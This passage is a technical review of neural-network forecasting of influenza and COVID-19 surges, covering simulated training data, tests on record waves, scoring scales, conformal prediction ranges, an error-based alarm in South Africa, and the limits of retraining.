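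Influpaint forecasts US influenza admissions with a method adapted from image generators. Lemaitre and Lessler (2026), in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, represent each season as a picture with weeks along one side, states along the other, and brightness showing hospital admissions. They train a network to remove random noise from these pictures, so that it can produce a new season from pure noise. To make a forecast, they keep the observed weeks and have the network fill in the rest. Repeating this 512 times gives a range of possible seasons.

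Its best training set contained 1,240 simulated seasons and only 20 different real ones. Lemaitre and Lessler repeated the real seasons until they made up 30% of the training data, so each appeared about 45 times. Thirteen of the real seasons recorded the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, and they rescaled these to match the peaks in the simulated seasons.

They then changed the mix and scored the forecasts over the 2023–24 and 2024–25 seasons.

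| Training data | Different seasons | Total WIS | Compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% real, 70% simulated | 1,260 | 647,816 | |
| 70% real, 30% simulated | 1,260 | 704,939 | 9% worse |
| Real only | 20 | 707,704 | 9% worse |
| Simulated only | 1,240 | 724,125 | 12% worse |

Here, training on simulations alone gave the worst forecasts, even though the simulations provided 62 times as many seasons as the real data. Osthus and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because they were forecasting a new disease whose closest real relatives were a poor match. Past influenza seasons, by contrast, are a good guide to the next one. Each row of the table seems to come from a single trained model, so the small gaps between the last three rows could be due to chance. In both studies, the best training set combined real and simulated data.

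Lemaitre and Lessler tried multiplying the size of their training seasons by random factors, in one version between 0.1 and 1.9. Together with random shifts in timing and added noise, this generally made the forecasts worse. Scaling a season changes its height but not how fast it grows or turns from growth to decline.

When Lemaitre and Lessler ran Influpaint retrospectively on corrected data for the severe 2024–25 season, its WIS was 19% below that of the CDC's ensemble, and its 90% ranges contained 85% of outcomes. The forecasts they submitted in real time that season ranked first of 36 models by WIS but 11th by WIS relative to a baseline, and their 90% ranges contained only 53% of outcomes. The 11th place is probably the fairer guide, because the ranking included any model that submitted at least 70% of the forecasts, and skipping some of the hardest weeks can lower a model's average WIS.

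The ranges may have failed in real time because Influpaint does not correct for late reports. If hospitals have reported only part of last week's admissions, the model treats the low number as exact and fills in a season to match. An earlier version ranked 24th of 27 by WIS in real time in the previous, moderate season, and Lemaitre and Lessler have changed the method since. Because the model keeps changing, a single good season is weak evidence that it can handle a surge.

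### Simulations fitted to a current wave

A simulation can also start from the wave in progress. Fong and Yeung (2023) took this approach for the German COVID-19 Forecast Hub in *Deep COVID-19 Forecasting for Multiple States with Data Augmentation*. They were concerned that a network trained on Germany's past data could not anticipate the exceptionally high case numbers of November 2021. For each of the 16 German states, they fitted a simple epidemic model to the latest two to four weeks of data, drew many sets of rates close to the fitted ones, and ran the model 14 days ahead with each set. During a record wave, these simulated trends could rise above any recorded count.

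The submitted version used the simulated trends for validation, which freed the latest real data for training. The table covers forecasts of weekly cases from June 2021 to February 2022.

| Use of simulated trends | Average error | WIS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,789 | 7,019 |
| As extra training data | 8,720 | 7,571 |
| For validation | 8,556 | 7,978 |

The simulations made the central forecasts slightly more accurate, but the WIS rose by 8% to 14%. Fong and Yeung found that the network's ranges narrowed as cases rose or fell faster, when they should have widened. They think the simulated curves may have been too smooth and simple. A network trained on noise-free waves doesn't learn how uncertain forecasts are during rapid growth, so the reporting noise in MutAntiGen's and Mantis's training data matters.

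The benefit also shrank as Omicron spread. Using simulated trends for validation lowered the average error by 10% up to 1 January 2022, but by less than 3% over the longer period to February. Fong and Yeung say their simple model may not have captured how the variants interact. They compared two forecast dates, and the simulated data were much closer to what happened after the July 2021 date than after the one in late January 2022.

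A similar study in Italy used simulations to add data points to a wave without making the wave larger. Dimarco, Ferrarese and Pareschi (2025), in *Augmented data and neural networks for robust epidemic forecasting*, fitted an epidemic model to the second COVID-19 wave in Lombardy. They used the model to produce five values a day, instead of the one in the real record, for several possible recovery rates. A network trained on these values up to 8 January 2021 forecast the next ten days with a maximum error about one sixth as large as that of the same network trained on real data. However, simulated data made the forecasts slightly worse for people aged 75 and over.

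The test days came after the wave's peak, so the test did not include a surge beyond the training range. Dimarco and colleagues had also fitted the epidemic model to data up to 18 January, the last day of the test. The network did not train on simulated values for the test days, but the fit for each day used reported data from up to four days later, so the last training values contained some information about the test days. In a longer test, they stopped training on 19 November, before the peak. A physics-informed network captured the peak, but the network that forecast from past values did not, even with simulated training data.

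### Events that nobody simulated

*Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* limits its claims to diseases represented in its library. The same limit applies to neural networks trained on simulations, such as Mantis. In Mantis's published settings for person-to-person spread, the transmission rate β lies between 0.2 and 0.235 a day, and people recover at a rate of at least 0.1 a day. Without seasonal swings or super-spreading events, which can speed up growth, the fastest wave grows by about 14% a day and infections double in a little over five days. If a seasonal peak raised transmission by half, infections would double in about three days. A variant that doubled every two days would still spread faster than nearly all of these simulated epidemics.

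How a simulator models immunity matters even more. In Mantis's equations, recovered people become susceptible again at a rate of at most 0.0075 a day, so no more than about 20% of immune people lose their protection in a month. Mantis therefore cannot simulate a sudden loss like the one in the earlier vaccine example, where a new variant removed the protection of over 60% of protected people at once. MutAntiGen can produce waves caused by such a loss, because its designers built it to study how influenza evolves to escape immunity.

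Mantis's simulator has a similar gap in how it models reporting. During Omicron, overloaded laboratories detected a smaller share of infections. In the simulator, this share changes once, along a smooth curve. Going by the published ranges, it rises in about 95% of the simulations that include this change, and in the rest the largest possible fall is from 40% to 25%. These examples give a network little training in recognizing that a flat case count may be a sign of overloaded testing.

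Designers can add any of these events once they know about them. The Mantis paper cites COVID-19 research to support its ranges for the latent period and loss of immunity. Mantis had no COVID-19 case data in training, but its simulations drew on what scientists had learned from the pandemic, which a team building a simulator in 2019 would have had to guess.

By default, Reservoir discards outbreaks that die out almost at once, usually those with fewer than ten infections, and draws new ones. Outbreaks that barely spread are therefore rarer in the dataset than the designers' chosen settings would produce, and a network trained on it may overestimate the chance that a small new cluster will grow.

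Real data can fill some of the gaps in simulated data, since they contain reporting faults that nobody would think to simulate. That may be one reason mixtures of the two did best for both COVID-19 and influenza. But records of past epidemics cannot include a kind of event that has never happened, and a simulator will produce one only if its designers thought of it or it follows from rules they wrote for another purpose.

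## Checking a forecaster before and during a surge

Every remedy so far has gaps that may appear only in a record wave. A health agency therefore needs to test its own forecaster before a surge and have a way to notice quickly if the forecasts start to fail.

### Testing on a record wave

To test whether a model extrapolates, a modeller excludes the largest wave from both the training data and the choice of the model's settings. The ratio of the test peak to the training peak shows how far the model had to extrapolate. Omicron was a mild test for models of US hospital admissions (a ratio of about 1.3) and a severe one for models of reported cases (more than 3). A test with a ratio below 1, such as Banerjee and colleagues' test, which stopped before Omicron, provides no evidence about extrapolation, even if the errors are small.

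The peaks should be on the scale the network uses. Suppose a state's admissions peak at 60 per 100,000 people, twice its own earlier record of 30. If the network trained on all states together and another state had already reached 75, the ratio of the new peak to the highest training peak is 0.8 rather than 2.

A record has only one largest wave, but any earlier wave that exceeded all those before it can also serve as a test. If successive waves peaked at 1,500, 4,000 and 6,000 cases, the modeller can train on the first and test on the second, whose peak is 2.7 times as high, then train on the first two and test on the third, whose peak is 1.5 times as high as the second's.

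Training data should always come from before the test period. In *Neural network models for influenza forecasting with associated uncertainty using Web search*, Morris, Hayes and colleagues (2023) compared their networks with Dante, a statistical model that had won the CDC's influenza forecasting challenge. Dante did too poorly for a useful comparison when trained only on earlier seasons, so they trained Dante and the networks on every season except the test one. This included later seasons, which would not have been available when forecasting, and they warn readers about this.

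Using the data as first reported matters just as much. Suppose true cases on three successive days are 1,000, 1,050 and 1,103, but laboratories have so far reported all of the first day's cases, 90% of the second's and 75% of the third's. The forecaster receives 1,000, 945 and 827, so a growing epidemic appears to be shrinking. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) measures this problem by comparing estimates made from the data as they arrived with estimates for the same dates made from the final dataset. Some hospital counts there were later revised down.

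Past revisions can also show how uncertain the newest figures are. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) builds ranges for the current reproduction number from the sizes of earlier revisions. On simulated influenza, the stated and actual coverage of these ranges differed by 4 percentage points on average, while a standard 95% range contained the true value only 51% of the time. The method should keep working in a surge if reporting delays stay similar, but overloaded laboratories would change them.

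Models should also be compared at the same horizon. Morris and colleagues count days ahead from the latest published influenza figure, which is about two weeks old, but their networks also use Google searches up to the present. Their "seven days ahead" forecast is therefore for a day a week in the past, and the network uses search data from the week after that day. They acknowledge this and call it hindcasting. A baseline without the search data has a harder task than the networks. In Satwani and Mishra's study, the mismatched persistence baseline had a much easier task than the model it was compared with.

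Averages over a whole year can hide failures like the US ensemble's coverage of below 50% in growth phases. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) starts forecasts from six dates ten days apart in each of three US waves to compare growth, peak and decline. Lopez and colleagues compared models in pairs, which helps to account for forecasts that some teams did not submit.

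The choice of test dates matters too. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) adds a peak-aware adjustment to three forecasting methods. The adjustment cut the average error by 10.2% overall and by 20.7% in the first Omicron wave. But the study's dates for that wave run from 1 January to 1 March 2022, which leaves out the climb in December.

### Scoring on counts and on a log scale

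A model can score better than another on counts but worse on a log scale. In this example, two models each make one forecast early in a wave and one just after its peak.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Early rise, when 1,000 cases occur | forecasts 400 | forecasts 950 |
| After the peak, when 10,000 cases occur | forecasts 11,000 | forecasts 14,000 |
| Average error in cases | 800 | 2,025 |
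| Average error in natural logs | 0.51 | 0.19 |

Model A scores better on counts because its forecast after the peak missed by only 1,000 cases. Model B scores better on the log scale because it predicted the early rise, which model A missed by more than half. A hospital would prefer B for deciding when to open beds and A for deciding when to close them.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, found the same pattern in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Scoring on a log scale penalized models more for missing the start of a rise, and less for missing the downturn after a peak, than scoring on the natural scale. The Hub's ensemble ranked first on both scales, but the rankings of other models changed.

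The argument for scoring forecasts on a log scale starts from exponential growth. Suppose 1,000 daily cases grow at a continuous rate of 0.10 a day and reach 4,055 after 14 days. A forecaster who assumes a rate of 0.05 predicts 2,014, which is 2,041 too low. One who assumes 0.15 predicts 8,166, which is 4,111 too high. Both growth rates are wrong by the same amount, and both forecasts are off by 0.7 on the natural log scale. Scoring on counts penalises the high forecast twice as much, so it favours models that underestimate growth while a wave is rising.

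The WIS on counts also gives surge weeks the most weight. In the European data, a tenfold rise in forecast cases was associated with a WIS about 7.5 times as large for forecasts made two weeks ahead. This weighting suits a test of performance in a surge, but it means one wave can determine a whole year's ranking.

Bosse and colleagues add 1 to every count before taking logs because the log of zero is undefined. They warn that taking the log of the score instead of the forecasts can reward overconfident models. They recommend scoring on both the log and count scales, which seems right for surges because the log scale shows how well a model predicted the growth, while the count scale shows how many beds a hospital would have been short.

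### How a network produces a range

The simplest way to produce a forecast range is to train several copies of a network from different random starting points and use the spread of their forecasts. A Bayesian neural network does something similar by drawing its weights from a probability distribution. Outside the training data, the copies' forecasts may have different slopes, which widens the range. But if every copy has learned that waves turn at 6,000 cases, they will all give the same wrong forecast and the range will stay narrow.

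A second method has the network output a variance along with its central forecast. The network learns this variance from its errors in past data, so training provides no measure of how large its errors might be in conditions absent from that data. Morris's thesis, *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks*, demonstrates this with a made-up curve. The networks trained on inputs between −1 and 1 and made predictions from −1.25 to 1.25. The network with a predicted variance was the most accurate inside the training range, but its uncertainty did not increase outside it. Uncertainty did increase for two networks with uncertain weights, though nobody can say how much it should have increased.

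Quantile regression trains the network to output the ends of the range directly. For the 95th percentile, the loss is 0.95 for every case by which the output is too low and 0.05 for every case by which it is too high. Minimising this loss pushes the output up until about 95% of training outcomes fall below it. The upper limit is a network output, so it can level off at the old record just as a central forecast can.

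### Neural influenza forecasts in a severe season

Morris and colleagues combined uncertain weights with a predicted variance in a feedforward network, a plain recurrent network and an iterative recurrent network, which forecast one day at a time and took each forecast back in as input. The networks forecast the share of US doctor visits for influenza-like illness in four seasons, without retraining during a season. The table shows the results for forecasts 14 days past the latest published figure. The log penalty rises when a forecast gives little probability to what happened.

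| Network | Error, 2018–19 (percentage points) | Error, 2017–18 (percentage points) | Log penalty, 2018–19 | Log penalty, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative recurrent | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Plain recurrent | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 3.28 |
| Feedforward | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

In 2018–19, the two recurrent networks performed about equally well. In the severe 2017–18 season, the plain network's error tripled and its prediction ranges stayed too narrow. On average, it assigned the observed rate about one-fourteenth of the probability that the iterative network did. An agency that had tested only on ordinary seasons could not have told the two apart. The training data included the 2009 pandemic, so 2017–18 may not have exceeded the training range.

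The iterative network had a different fault in that its ranges barely widened as it forecast further ahead. Morris's thesis attributes this to the network drawing new weights for every forecast day, which made the random errors partly cancel. If the daily change is uncertain by 0.1, drawing it afresh each day gives an uncertainty of 0.1 × √28, or about 0.5, after 28 days, while drawing it once and keeping it gives 0.1 × 28 = 2.8. The second calculation is more realistic because a wrong growth rate in an epidemic usually stays wrong for weeks.

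A revised network that draws its weights once per forecast had better-calibrated ranges overall, though its average error was about 8% larger. Its ranges were still poor three and four weeks ahead in 2017–18. After day 14 it had no real search data and used its own forecasts of searches, which tended to resemble the training data. Its predicted variance then fell even though the forecast was becoming less reliable.

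### Conformal ranges

Conformal prediction sets the width of a range from a model's past errors. If 95% of past errors were below 300 cases, the 95% range is the forecast plus or minus 300. The method works with any forecaster, and its coverage is guaranteed if past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In a wave ten times larger, the same percentage error would be 3,000 cases, and the range would miss the true count. Dividing the errors by the size of the forecast would fix that, but the range would still be too narrow if a new variant made the model's percentage errors much larger. Morris's thesis avoids conformal prediction for this reason.

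Adaptive versions adjust the width after each outcome. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, start from the rule

q(t+1) = q(t) + η · (err(t) − α)

where q is the half-width of the range, α is the target miss rate, and err is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With 80% ranges and η = 100 cases, a miss widens the range by 80 cases on each side and a hit narrows it by 20. Four hits undo one miss, so over a long period about 80% of outcomes fall inside. But widening from 300 to 3,000 cases would take 34 misses in a row.

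The mathematical guarantee is also weak for a single wave. After T forecasts, the average miss rate is within (b + η)/(ηT) of its target, where b is the largest possible error. If b is ten times η, this limit is 11 percentage points after 100 weekly forecasts. After ten, it is more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that, without assumptions about the data, only an infinitely wide range could guarantee coverage at a particular time.

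They therefore add a second model that predicts the forecaster's next errors. They tested it on the Forecast Hub ensemble's four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, where the 80% ranges missed the actual number in eight of ten weeks during the winter wave of 2020–21. The adjusted ranges missed in three. They had trained the second model on the ensemble's errors in all 50 states, many of which had their winter waves at about the same time. The result is encouraging because it comes from a record wave, but the test was retrospective and they chose some settings by rule of thumb.

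Li and Rodríguez (2024) found in *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting* that many adaptive methods adjust each range separately, so an 80% range can become wider than the 95% range. The CDC rejects such forecasts. Their neural network adjusts all the ranges together and can also use data such as mobility, which may change before the forecast errors do.

*TREA-Net* (2026) also updates its conformal errors as new data arrive. Its 90% ranges contained nearly all outcomes in four examples of dengue forecasts from Malaysia and Mexico. It changed the forecast substantially in two of them, both times lowering forecasts that had stayed too high, so these examples provide little evidence about how it would perform in an unexpectedly large wave.

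Detecting a change in the data is not enough to predict whether a forecaster's ranges will fail. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight supply-chain classifiers through the start of COVID-19. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight, but coverage fell by 0.1 to 77 percentage points. Adaptive conformal prediction restored average coverage but made the predictions much less informative. The study did not include epidemic forecasts, but its results suggest monitoring a model's errors as well as its inputs.

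### An alarm based on forecast errors

Stevenson, Hayasi and colleagues (2021), in *Development of an Early Alert System for an Additional Wave of COVID-19*, built the South African alarm described earlier, which relies on an LSTM that fails when a new wave begins. Each day the system calculates

relative difference = (actual cases − forecast cases) / forecast cases

and issues a warning after two days in a row above the province's threshold. In Gauteng, where the threshold was 3.2, a forecast of 500 cases would need more than 2,100 actual cases. Stevenson and colleagues set each threshold above every error from the quiet period, so there could be no false alarms in the data used to set it.

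They report no lead times and no count of false alarms in later use, but the thresholds give an idea of the delay. The last column below shows the estimated delay if cases grow 10% a day from the forecast level while the forecast stays flat.

| Province | Threshold | Second wave detected | Days of growth to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Cape | 0.65 | 23 December 2020 | about 5 |
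| Eastern Cape | 1.4 | 21 October 2020 | about 9 |
| Gauteng | 3.2 | 7 December 2020 | about 15 |
| KwaZulu-Natal | 13.4 | 1 December 2020 | about 28 |

The actual delay could be longer, because the team retrained the network every week and its forecasts might rise with the cases. The team removed the previous wave from the training data so that the network would not learn to forecast a wave. Mobility reports also arrived a week late.

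Stevenson and colleagues judged the detected dates accurate and said that no one could have identified them confidently from daily cases alone. They did not test a simpler alarm, such as one based on repeating the previous 14 days of cases. That might have worked almost as well, since on the one date they used to compare forecasts, the repeat's error was 80.0 and the LSTM's was 76.6. They also reported that the system had detected the start of the third wave, which is better evidence because they had designed it before that wave. The alarm can detect a change but can't predict how high the wave will go.

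### What retraining can and cannot repair

Retraining a model early in a surge gives it few new examples to learn from. Suppose a surge is six weeks old and a network forecasts weekly cases four weeks ahead. For each region, only the input windows ending in the first and second weeks of the surge have known outcomes, so the network has two examples of what follows a surge window, both from the growth phase. Pooling 50 states gives 100 examples, but they largely describe the same wave.

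Retraining may not fit the network's weights to the newest observations. Lyu and colleagues train on only the first 80 of the 100 observations in each retraining window and use the newest 20 to choose between versions of the model. With daily data, a surge less than three weeks old falls entirely within those 20 days.

Retraining does not remove an output ceiling either. It only raises a random forest's ceiling to the highest case count so far, so if cases grow 40% a week, its forecasts are still at least 29% too low one week ahead and 74% too low four weeks ahead.

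A few weeks of data can correct a simple quantity that has changed, such as the number of reported cases per hospital admission. *TERN* (2026), an influenza forecaster, makes small corrections of this kind. Each time a new figure arrives, it can take one training step on all the data so far, or change how much weight it gives to last year's value for the same week. It chooses that weight from the last 12 forecasts whose outcomes are known, all of which were made at least one forecast horizon ago.

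*TERN* can also forecast a correction to the average of the past two seasons, and it shrinks that correction at longer horizons. If the average is 2,000 cases and the network's correction is 4,000, the forecast is 4,000 cases at three weeks ahead but 2,200 at 15 weeks. The shrinkage probably helps in ordinary seasons, but it would lower forecasts in a record one.

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *EpiEvolve* that updating a language model's weights barely helped. They trained the model to forecast each US state's COVID-19 hospitalisation trend as one of five classes, from a substantial fall to a substantial rise. They then ran it week by week from June 2021 to December 2022, revealing the outcomes only after each forecast.

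| Method | Accuracy, first Omicron wave (BA.1) | Accuracy, BA.5 wave | Accuracy, whole period | Weeks to recover after a new variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 0.713 | 0.431 | 0.561 | 5 |
| Periodic retraining of the weights | 0.700 | 0.460 | 0.566 | 5 |
| Memory of past errors (EpiEvolve) | 0.751 | 0.563 | 0.629 | 2 |

Retraining made the model slightly worse in the first two Omicron waves (BA.1 and BA.2) and slightly better in the next two (BA.5 and BQ.1). EpiEvolve leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores past forecasts and outcomes, along with short written lessons, and adds the most relevant ones to the model's input. Without this memory, the model forecast a stable trend in the second week of Florida's BA.5 wave. When given records of Florida's first Omicron wave and the current rise in Georgia, it correctly forecast a moderate increase.

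A "substantial rise" in this test could mean twice as many admissions or ten times as many, so the accuracy figures do not show whether the model could forecast a record peak. The language model, Qwen3, dates from 2025, so its original training text probably described these waves. Lu and colleagues gave it only data from before each forecast, but they could not remove what it had already learned.

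Forecasters sometimes know about a change before the data show it. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) gives a pretrained model earlier examples, the date of a policy change, and whether cases should rise or fall, without retraining it. Forecasts improved most when they spanned the change. This could help with an announced lockdown, but for a new variant someone would first have to estimate its effect.

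Retraining a network before the peak cannot show it how the current wave will end, because every new example comes from a period of growth. The network may even learn that large counts keep rising, and overshoot as a result. The peak-aware adjustment in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* illustrates this difficulty in a simulated epidemic with two waves. Its strength was zero before the first wave and rose to about 1 by day 140, as the model learned from that wave. The adjusted forecasts were clearly better than the ordinary ones before the second peak, but identical to them at the start of the first wave.
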